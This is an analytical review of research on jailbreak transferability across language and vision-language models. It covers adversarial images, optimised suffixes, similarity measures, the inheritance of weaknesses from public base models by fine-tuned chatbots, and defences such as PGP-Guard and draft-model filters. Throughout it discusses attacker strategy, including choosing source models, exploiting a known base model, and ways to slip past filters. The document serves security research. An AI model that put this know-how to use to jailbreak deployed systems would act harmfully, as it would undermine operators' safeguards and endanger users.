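The proof is sound, but it makes the strong assumption that the two networks differ only by a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than that. If $Q$ can also stretch the representation, the ratio is no longer a cosine, and the attack can even harm the second network more than the first.

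A rotation also implies equal transfer in both directions, since the angle is the same either way. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that altered images did not always transfer equally well in both directions between models that match pictures to captions. Those attacks changed the input, so they don't test the theorem directly, but the uneven transfer is a reason to doubt that rotation captures how real models differ.

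The proof also doesn't establish that an attack using a picture counts as an attack on the representation. Users upload pictures just as they type text, and the same pictures would jailbreak two models that responded identically to every picture. The explanation therefore needs evidence that vision-language models respond differently to these altered pictures.

### Classifiers, soft prompts and text attacks

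Gupta and colleagues first tested the distinction on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random starting point of their training. They looked for a single change that would make classifiers mistake 20 pictures of one class for another class. Changes to the pictures worked about as well on other classifiers as on the source classifiers, which were the ones used to find the change, or slightly less well. Changes to the internal representations worked on the source classifiers but seldom on others, though changes at the first layer occasionally transferred. Using up to seven source classifiers made no apparent difference.

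For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sets of numbers inserted where the representations of words would normally go. A soft prompt need not correspond to any real text. They optimised soft prompts on eight language models and tried each one on other models with representations of the same size. The soft prompts mostly had no effect on the other models. Success on the source models also varied widely between five repeated runs, which Gupta and colleagues say limits what they can conclude.

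The third experiment tested text attacks on vision-language models to see whether text would transfer where images had not. Gupta and colleagues used 16 adapter-based models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mostly used. They optimised each text on two models and tested it on the other 14, without giving any model an image. A single text could succeed on 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the held-out model. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target used the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

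Because the models saw no pictures, this was in effect a test of text attacks on language models, some of them fine-tuned versions of the same one. That probably made transfer easier. The comparison with images is still informative, because the images of Schaeffer and colleagues had failed even between models that shared a language model. But results ranged from 0% to 100%, so an attacker with one text and an unknown target can't rely on it working and has good reason to find out which language model the chatbot uses.

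### When representations line up

If the explanation is right, attacks on the representation should transfer between models whose representations are nearly the same. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other copies as on the one they were made for.

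Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two models' representations of the same text, was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for models from different developers. Centered kernel alignment compares the overall pattern of similarities among many texts, and rotating one model's representations does not affect it. Some pairs of unrelated models also scored as high as 0.99 on this measure, yet soft prompts mostly failed between unrelated models. The theorem predicts this, since two models can organise information in the same way but represent it in different directions.

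Gupta and colleagues also measured how vision-language models represent 100 ordinary pictures. No two models had similar representations just after the projector, but models that shared a language model had very similar ones by its last layer. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the attack transferred. This result supports the idea that the projector blocks transfer, and fits the failure on the two-stage model. An outsider can't use this attack, because they can upload a picture but can't insert numbers after the projector.

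The explanation fits early-fusion models less well, because a model such as Chameleon receives a picture as tokens, much as it receives text. Image attacks still transferred less well than text attacks in the tests by Rando and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues did not test early-fusion models, but suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer. That may be true, but without measurements the suggestion comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain.

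Gupta and colleagues also raise the possibility that larger models will develop more similar representations, which could make attacks on those representations transfer widely. But Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear transformation could align existing models' representations of images with those of language, and they expect the mismatch to persist as models grow. They compared vision with language, however, so their result leaves open whether two vision-language models might come to represent images alike.

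### Images that fit one model too closely

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation for the failures, which is that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. An attacker who optimises 20 tokens of text has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while the images in their experiments had about 10 to the power of two million. With so many options, the search can almost always find an image that exploits quirks of the source models, even eight at once, without exploiting a weakness that other models share.

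In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that their jailbreak images stopped working even on the source model after tiny changes to the pixels or the model's weights. As the search went on, the images depended more on fine detail that carries little meaning. The researchers then changed the search to reduce this dependence, using the adapter-based LLaVA-v1.5-7B as the source and allowing 100 images per request.

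| Target | Success rates on three sets of requests |
|---|---|
| Three adapter-based models | 28% to 92% |
| Two early-fusion models | 2% to 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% to 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% to 5% |
| GPT-5 | 1% to 3% |

The 92% was measured on a model that, like the source, was built on the language model Vicuna, so it isn't a good guide to an unfamiliar target. On one of the three sets, with only one image per request, the success rates were 3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% on GPT-5 and 0% on Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker with only this method would gain little by learning which of these closed models a chatbot ran.

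*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the 2024 results. Cui and colleagues made a single image using one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on five other open models with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 6% for plain requests to 52% with the attack. The attack also reworded each request, so the increase isn't due to the image alone. Cui and colleagues also tested the rewording by itself on four of the five models.

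| Target | Plain request | Reworded request | Reworded request and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The rewording accounted for almost all of the attack's success on LLaVA-v1.6, but the image made a large difference on the other three models, including GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer. The image jailbreak therefore transferred from one source model to unfamiliar targets, whereas the 2024 experiments had found no comparable transfer.

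When Cui and colleagues removed their restrictions on the image's appearance, the average across these four targets fell from 58% to 30%, only slightly above the 26% for rewording alone. This fits the idea that earlier images were too loosely restricted. The restricted images contained shapes resembling letters, which many vision-language models learn to recognise. Gupta and colleagues' account is consistent with this if different models represent such shapes in similar ways, but it then applies mainly to images with meaningless patterns.

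Results on closed models were more modest. On a milder set of requests, the full attack succeeded an average of 32% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 20% for plain requests. Cui and colleagues did not report results for the rewording alone on these models, so some or all of the 12-point gain may be due to the rewording. All three models are also small, and the attack generally transferred less well to larger open models.

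### Pictures that models misread

Altered images transfer far better when the attacker wants a model to misread a picture than when the attacker wants it to comply with a harmful request. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered photographs so that models would describe a different, chosen scene. They made the changes using three open image encoders, without querying the target models. An attack counted as successful if a judge model found the description similar enough to a description of the chosen scene.

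The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. It also beat six earlier methods on all 24 models tested, so an attacker choosing among the seven would gain nothing from knowing the model's name. These attacks used a new alteration for each photograph. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for one alteration that would work on any photograph. Their method beat the best earlier one of that kind by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

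These images enter the model by the same route as a jailbreak image, so that route can't be the whole reason jailbreak images fail on other models. A likelier reason is that models interpret pictures in largely the same way, so an attack can exploit that shared interpretation in all of them. Developers train refusals separately, so a meaningless pattern that defeats one model's refusals may not work on another.

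Making a model misread a picture can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues altered unsafe images and asked models whether the images were safe. Averaged over four kinds of unsafe content, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. An operator who screens uploaded pictures with a vision-language model therefore can't rely on hiding the model's name to protect the filter.

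## What predicts transfer among twenty open models

In the experiments so far, attack text transferred well between some models and hardly at all between others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurable properties that would predict when an attack would transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied a published collection of 33 jailbreak strategies, including role-play, persuasion and encoding the request, to each of 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each of the resulting 10,329 inputs ten times, giving about two million answers in total.

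### Strength and success

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full and specific help with the harmful request. If an attack's ten answers from a model score $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$, then

$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max_j s_j$$

An attack that gets one perfect score and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

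The success score suits an attacker who can send the same message ten times and keep the best reply. It overstates the success of an attacker who gets only one try, for whom the average score matters more.

### Comparing what models treat as similar

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by checking whether they represent the same prompts as close together. For each prompt, they found its nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest internal representations. Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each.

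| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Python error | Database query | Database query |
| Database query | Python error | Bread recipe |

Each row gives one link per model, from a prompt to its neighbour. The two models share three links and have five distinct links in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

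The real measurement used 10,000 prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. The prompts were harmless, which keeps the measure separate from the models' refusals. Similarity between models rarely exceeded 0.5, a score at which they share about 67 of a typical prompt's 100 neighbours. Two unrelated lists would share about one. The researchers took the representations from about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers because that depth predicted transfer best, which may make the results look slightly stronger than they are.

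Rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change which prompts are neighbours. It would stop the attacks in Gupta and colleagues' proof from transferring, because those act on representations, but the jailbreaks here are text, which a rotation doesn't affect.

Later work gives some support to this choice of measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise because networks get larger. After they corrected for size, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this agreement did not extend to the distances between those neighbours. Angell and colleagues (2025) did not correct their scores for size, so it may still account for some of the differences between pairs.

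### What the AUROC measures

Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target. They counted an attack as successful if its best answer from the target scored at least 0.5. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target.

Their statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful attack was stronger on the source than every failed one.

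The AUROC does not measure how often attacks succeed, as another invented example makes clear.

| Strength on the source | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.7 | fails | succeeds |
| 0.5 | fails | succeeds |
| 0.3 | fails | succeeds |
| 0.1 | fails | fails |

The AUROC is 1 for both targets, although 20% of attacks succeed on the first and 80% on the second. When the AUROC is high, an attacker can tell which attacks to try first, but not how likely they are to work. The AUROC can also be high partly because most models will answer some mild requests under almost any strategy.

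Similarity is the same in both directions, so Angell and colleagues averaged the two AUROCs for each pair of models. This leaves 190 distinct values and hides any pair in which attacks transfer well in only one direction.

### Similar models never showed weak transfer

Attacks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on others, and strength predicted success better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC. But some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC, so an operator can't assume that an unusual model is safe from attacks developed elsewhere.

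The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But this is weak evidence for a trend, because only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form only 15 pairs, four of them within a single family.

Shared model families complicate the whole comparison. Of the 190 pairs, 57 consist of two models from the same family, and developers tend to reuse training data and safety methods from one model to the next. Similar representations might therefore correlate with transfer without causing it.

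### Making one model more like another

To test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made some source models more similar to their targets. They chose three pairs, each with a source and target from different families, and trained the source to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests only. They also took steps to preserve the source's own refusals.

In the pair with the largest models, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Transfer increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of attacks and for new attacks developed on the retrained source.

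This is better evidence of causation than the comparison of 190 pairs, because the target stayed the same and the source was trained on none of the target's refusals. It isn't conclusive, since imitation changes other things about a model besides its nearest neighbours, and transfer did not closely follow similarity during training. The researchers also measured transfer only for attacks that were strong on the source, and retraining can change which attacks those are. If the retrained source resists weaker attacks, the attacks that still work on it would probably do better on any target. Training a source on a third model's answers would help separate these explanations.

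The conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), presents transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". The 2025 experiments didn't vary the models' safety training, so they support the role of representations better than they rule out the role of safety training.

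Retraining a source this way requires access to the target. The experiments used the target's answers to about 52,000 harmless prompts, which a no-box attacker can't collect. An attacker who can chat with an unknown model could collect them without learning its name, but the operator of a shop's chatbot would probably notice tens of thousands of unrelated questions. Identifying the model with AdaptPrint takes about six messages, and if the model is open-weight, the attacker can download it instead of training an imitation.

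### Why a strong attack may or may not carry over

An attack's strength measures how well it works but doesn't explain why. To find an explanation, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied optimised text like that of Zou and colleagues. For each of four open models, they subtracted the average representation of harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is called the refusal direction. Earlier work had found that adding it to a model's representations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful requests less often.

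The researchers made 10,000 attack texts on each model. The texts that moved a request's representation furthest away from refusal tended to work on more other requests. When they changed the search on Llama-3.2-1B to favour this movement, the share of successful attempts rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports the explanation, although the gain is small and most of the study concerns transfer between requests on a single model.

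Texts made on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen-2.5-3B more often than texts made on Qwen worked on Llama. A difference like this would not show up in Angell and colleagues' averages.

Different jailbreaks may also work in a similar way inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used one class of jailbreaks to derive a change to a model's internal representations, and found that the change also made dissimilar classes less effective. If several models share the weakness these jailbreaks exploit, that would help explain why an attack that is strong on one model is often strong on another.

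Overfitting can make a jailbreak less likely to transfer. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a jailbreak in turn to measure how much each affected the model's interpretation of the user's intent. In one example, added text optimised on Llama-2-7B accounted for 63% of the effect on that model but only 35% on Llama-2-13B. The harmful words therefore had more influence on the larger model, which could still recognise the request as harmful. Swapping the two halves of the added text reduced its share to 40% even on Llama-2-7B.

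A jailbreak can be strong on its source model because it exploits a weakness that many models share or because it fits that model closely. Angell and colleagues did not optimise their fixed attacks on the models they tested, so close fit should matter less in their results. An attacker who has optimised a jailbreak on one model should measure its strength on another.

### The same training data, but different weaknesses

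Models trained on the same data can still have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 pretraining datasets and three existing models pretrained separately on each. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, then tested the resulting 150 small models, each with about a billion weights, on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

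| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts they fail on | A reliable jailbreak for one is reliable for the other | Same best attack template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | not given |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if the model refuses it at most one time in ten. This standard is looser than Angell and colleagues', because a reply can be useless without being a refusal. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but the same kind of gap between shared and separate runs appeared in a smaller check using human labels.

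The results suggest that sharing a pretraining run matters far more for transfer than sharing data. Repeating a run from the same random starting point also made little difference, because small variations in the computation were enough to produce a model with different weaknesses. The correlation between such repeats was only 0.844. Data mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for an estimated 49% of the differences in failure rate between models, though with a wide margin of error.

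Even models that shared neither data nor a training run agreed fairly well, probably in part because they had the same design and safety training. Models from different companies may agree less. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for much larger models, which are expensive to pretrain repeatedly.

An attacker who chooses templates by their strength on one model can't rely on small differences. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a separately pretrained model 25.3% of the time, even though both models had learned from the same data. When the lead was more than 20 points, the order reversed 8.9% of the time.

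### What an outsider can find out

An attacker who doesn't know which model a chatbot runs can measure each attack's strength without contacting the target, by running the attack repeatedly on downloaded models. Computing those models' similarity to the target requires the target's internal representations, which the attacker doesn't have.

A model's answers can partly substitute for its representations. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and mapped the models so that those with similar answers were close together. They predicted a new model's vulnerability from that of its neighbours on the map. Harmless prompts were about as useful for this as a typical category of harmful ones. When the researchers combined the map with the share of test prompts that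 succeeded, five randomly chosen prompts predicted vulnerability better than the average for the model's provider did.

A no-box attacker can't use this method because it needs replies from the target. It also predicts how vulnerable a model is overall, which doesn't tell an attacker which jailbreak to choose.

An attacker who gets no replies can guess the model's family, but the benefit is uncertain. In *JailBound*, prompts selected on Qwen2.5-14B transferred to ten other Qwen models at an average rate of 47.6% and to four Llama models at 35.4%. But the rate for Llama-3.2-1B was 50.2%, higher than for six of the ten Qwen models. *JailBound* cautions that these results do not show that family similarity causes transfer.

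A no-box attacker therefore does best to choose an attack that works well on several different open models. Such an attack can still fail badly on an unusual target, as it did on gpt-oss-20b in Shukla and colleagues' tests.

### Small draft models as a safeguard

If jailbreaks for a large model also work on small ones, an operator can use a small model to detect them. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues built a filter on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Before a prompt reaches the main model, a very small draft model writes 20 replies to it. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, reads each reply together with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. If more than 15% of the replies (at least four of the 20) are labeled unsafe, the filter blocks the prompt. The user never sees these replies, so they don't have to be good answers.

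An attack doesn't have to transfer every time for this to work, because harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts, while many jailbreaks produced at least a few.

Cai and colleagues tested the filter with jailbreaks for Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. They compared it with Llama Guard 2 in two setups, one reading only the prompt and the other also reading the main model's finished reply. With OPT-125M, a draft model of 125 million weights, the filter's rate of missed attacks was on average 32.4% lower than the prompt-only guard's. The reduction was 57% for optimised gibberish but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, an attack that produces more natural text. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred less often to the small models.

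The filter lowered the rate of missed attacks by an average of 17.4% compared with the guard that waited for the finished reply, but results varied widely and it did worse in some cases. It was usually far quicker, detecting attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a full reply could take more than five minutes with Qwen1.5-72B on the researchers' equipment. All three arrangements accepted about 98% of harmless prompts.

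The filter may depend less on transfer than its design suggests. OPT-125M has no safety training to defeat, so it may write something unsafe simply because the request is harmful. That would still help the guard, which can detect a harmful reply more easily than a disguised request.

Cai and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the filter but did not test such attacks. They argue that it would be hard to optimise a text to work on the main model and fail on the draft model, because the two split text into tokens differently. Nurlanov and colleagues' search already avoids that difficulty by using only the probabilities of possible next words. An attacker might also use an encoding that a large model can read but a tiny one can't. The drafts would then be harmless nonsense, and the prompt would get through. As with other filters, an attacker can't work out from the main model's name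 whether there is a draft model or which one it is.

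## Chatbots fine-tuned from a public model

A company that wants its own model usually fine-tunes an open-weight one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2, because this is far cheaper than training from scratch. Some companies name the model they started from. *One Leak Away* (Tan et al.) gives Replit and Phind as examples. Anyone can then download that base model and develop a jailbreak on it without sending the chatbot a message. Whether the jailbreak also works on the chatbot depends on how many of the base model's weaknesses remain after fine-tuning.

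### Eight base models and forty fine-tuned versions

Tan and colleagues started from eight open models: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2. The larger Llama 2 has 13 billion parameters and the others have seven or eight billion. All eight were chat versions that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, though Tan and colleagues call them pretrained models.

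The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The resulting 40 models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. They then tested attacks with 100 requests from AdvBench, and counted an attack as transferring only if the same text worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

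A judge model classified answers as harmful or not. To check its classifications, two people read 50 answers that it had counted as successes. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete help in the other 13, so a stricter standard would lower the success rates.

### One attack at three levels of knowledge

GCG is the search method Zou and colleagues introduced in their 2023 experiment. Tan and colleagues used it in three ways. In the first, the attacker had the fine-tuned model's weights and optimised the text on that model. In the second, the attacker had only the base model. In the third, the attacker ignored the base model and used text optimised on a fixed ensemble of two source models.

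| Base model | Target's weights | Base model only | Fixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |
| Plain average | 49.8% | 21.9% | 13.1% |

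Each figure is an average over the five fine-tuned versions. Success rates differ as much between base models as between levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker who had only the base model succeeded more often against the Baichuan2 versions than an attacker with full access did against the Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 versions.

The ensemble's success rate was 40.2% on Llama 2 7B and below 22% on every other target. The ensemble consisted of Llama 2 7B itself and Vicuna 7B v1.5, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2. For that one target, then, the attacker who was meant to ignore the base was using it, along with a close relative. This worked better than using the base alone. Schaeffer and colleagues' images similarly transferred better when they attacked several relatives of the target at once. Without Llama 2 7B, the three averages are 50.1%, 21.5% and 9.2%, so knowing the base more than doubles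 GCG's success rate.

Even so, the ensemble is only one option for an attacker who doesn't know the base model. Another attack in the comparison translates the request into other languages and needs no source model. It averaged 17.1%, roughly midway between the ensemble's 13.1% and the 21.9% for GCG with the base.

When the researchers attacked the base models, GCG succeeded on 48.0% of requests on average, almost the same as its success rate on the fine-tuned models with full access. Fine-tuning therefore barely changed how often GCG could find a text that worked, but slightly more than half of the texts that worked on a base model failed on its fine-tuned versions.

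### A stronger attack with less access

The paper's own method, PGP, searches for attack text that shifts the base model's internal representations in directions associated with jailbreaks that still work after fine-tuning. Without access to the fine-tuned target, PGP succeeded 75.9% of the time on average. It beat GCG, which had full access to the target, on all eight families.

| Method | Target's weights | Base model only |
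|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.8% | 21.9% |
| AutoDAN | 60.3% | 37.3% |
| PGP | not tested | 75.9% |

Comparing PGP without the target's weights against GCG with them changes both the method and the attacker's knowledge, so it can't separate their effects. In these tests, the choice of method mattered more than access to the target. GCG did 28 percentage points worse without the weights, and AutoDAN did 23 points worse. With the same access, PGP did 54 points better than GCG.

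In an extreme case, PAIR succeeded on none of the requests against the five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, even though it could learn from the target's replies. PGP succeeded on 69.6% without any replies, and on 79.4% when Tan and colleagues let it learn from them as well. On Llama 2 7B itself, where PGP had the weights of the model it was attacking, it succeeded on 87%. For this method and model family, then, feedback raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, and full access might raise it by several more.

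PGP did better than GCG partly because it worked more often on the base models, with an average success rate of 94.5%. Its successful attacks also continued to work more often after fine-tuning, about 80% of the time compared with 46% for GCG.

The comparison is not quite equal, because PGP also learned from the other four fine-tuned versions of the same base, which GCG did not use. The researchers fine-tuned those four with the same settings as the target. An attacker can make or download similar models, but they may resemble a company's private model less closely. PGP doesn't seem to need many such models. Against one fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 59% of the time after learning from one other version and 67% after learning from three. Including a version trained on a task like the target's made no clear difference.

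### Starting from the wrong base

An attacker who doesn't know the base model can guess it. Tan and colleagues tested this by making PGP's text on one base and using it against models fine-tuned from another. The right base usually gave the best results, but many wrong ones still gave success rates above 60%. Text made on Qwen, Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 worked well against most targets, while text made on Llama 2 13B had an average success rate of only about 37% against other families. Text made on Qwen worked better against the fine-tuned DeepSeek model than against the fine-tuned Qwen model.

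An attacker with a strong method may therefore lose only 10 or 15 points by not knowing the base model, if they choose a good source model. With GCG, a much weaker method, the attacker loses more than half of the successes.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger dependence on the base model. It used merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training. The attacker knew the shared base but not which models the developer had merged or how. Like the attacker in Bose and colleagues' game, this attacker prepared for the most resistant model in the class.

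The attack succeeded on 61.3% to 89.1% of requests across six families of merged models, all of which refused the plain requests. GCG text made on the base model alone succeeded on 11.0% to 23.5%. Text made on one family worked much less well on merged models from another. The attack was considerably less successful on the separate models than on the merged ones, so merging may itself have weakened the refusals, and these results don't measure inheritance alone.

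### Predicting which texts will survive

If the base model affects whether an attack text still works after fine-tuning, its internal representations of the text might predict the outcome. Tan and colleagues recorded how a base model represented each attack text at every layer. They trained a simple classifier on these representations to predict whether the text would work on the fine-tuned versions, then tested it on a version left out of the training. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards, even when the left-out version was fine-tuned on mathematics and all the others on non-mathematical tasks.

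That accuracy is less impressive if most texts fail to transfer. GCG's texts transferred only about a quarter of the time on this family, so always predicting failure could also be right about 75% of the time. The signal is probably real, because the researchers balanced the test data for a closely related classifier and PGP used only layers that passed a statistical test against chance. But a text that failed on the base model also counted as not transferring, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise texts that work at all, rather than those that still work after fine-tuning.

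A classifier can predict transfer well and still be a poor guide for causing it. Two other kinds of classifier were more accurate at the last layer, at 82.7% and 80.5%, but PGP succeeded only 3% and 2% of the time when guided by them.

### Compression, adapters and further training

Operators often change a model after fine-tuning it. One common change is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Another is watermarking, which slightly biases the model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text. Instead of full fine-tuning, some operators use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Tan and colleagues tested PGP on all three, using models fine-tuned on one of the general instruction datasets.

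| Version of the fine-tuned model | PGP's average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.1% |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 76.3% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 73.5% |
| Watermarked | 75.9% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 77.0% |
| Further training on human preferences | 66.9% |

Only the further training made much difference. It rewarded answers that a general-purpose model of human preferences rated highly and penalized moving too far from the starting point. Safety training did somewhat better. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced PGP's average success across all 40 models from 75.9% to 64.9%, and adding examples that spell out the user's intent reduced it to 59.7%.

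*Snare* (2026) reports a very different result for LoRA. Attack text that worked well on three base models never worked on their LoRA-adapted versions. But text optimised directly on the adapted versions also failed, which suggests those models were hard to attack by any route. *Snare* is about defending models against optimised attack text, so its adapted versions are a poor guide to what happens when a company uses LoRA only to teach a model about its business.

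### Scrambling the base before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the operator secretly reorders some of the base model's internal units, rescales others, and makes compensating changes so that every answer stays the same. The operator then fine-tunes this scrambled copy. The public base model that an attacker can download gives the same answers as the scrambled copy did before fine-tuning, but computes them differently.

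PGP-Guard cut PGP's average success rate from 75.9% to 26.1%. The next best defence in the comparison, which retrains the model's internal representations to disrupt harmful answers, cut it to 58.6%. PGP-Guard had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, and the share of valid Python code on one programming task fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

Why the scrambling works is less clear. Tan and colleagues attribute the protection to the changed representations. But before fine-tuning, the scrambled copy gives the same answers as the original, so any jailbreak works equally well on both, as in Gupta and colleagues' proof about attacks on a model's input. The protection must therefore come from how the scrambled copy changes during fine-tuning. Reordering units should not affect that, since standard training methods treat all the units in a layer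 alike. Rescaling is the more likely cause, because it changes how much a small adjustment to a weight affects the model's answers.

The defence meets Kerckhoffs's standard better than hiding the model's name does, because only the particular scrambling has to stay secret, even if the attacker knows the base model and the method. Tan and colleagues also tried to guess the scrambling by randomly scrambling and fine-tuning their own copies, which took about 12 hours of GPU time per attempt. The best of ten attempts succeeded on 29.9% of requests on average, little better than not guessing. A more demanding test would be to optimise a single text to work on many scrambled copies at once.

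### Larger and more heavily retrained models

Most of these models are small by current standards, and the newest of the eight, Qwen2.5, came out in 2024. Tan and colleagues also tested PGP on two Llama models with 70 billion weights, where its average success was 59.2% for Llama 2 and 54.8% for Llama 3. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, which changes a model relatively little, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning of models that size might give different results.

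The fine-tuning was also light. Each model went through its dataset of 8,000 to 80,000 examples once. For a model with seven billion weights, this took about 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Training one Llama 2 model for longer or at different learning rates made little difference. But a commercial product such as Composer 2 can involve far more retraining than these experiments did.

Evidence from models that other people have fine-tuned is more indirect. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aimed to help developers recognise copies of their models. They optimised about 300 harmless prompts, each to make a base model slightly prefer one word to another, and checked whether other models had the same preferences. *ProFLingo* (2024) had earlier used a similar idea. Hu and colleagues collected 463 popular further-trained models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing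 site. Using only the models' replies, they recognised between 86.7% and 96.1% of the models derived from each of five base models, with at most 1.5% false alarms.

A model's responses to optimised text can survive the kinds of retraining that people do in practice. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues missed had lost much of their general ability, which suggests that these responses are less likely to be inherited the more a model differs from its base. But a preference between two harmless words isn't a jailbreak, and safety training may change refusals without changing such preferences.

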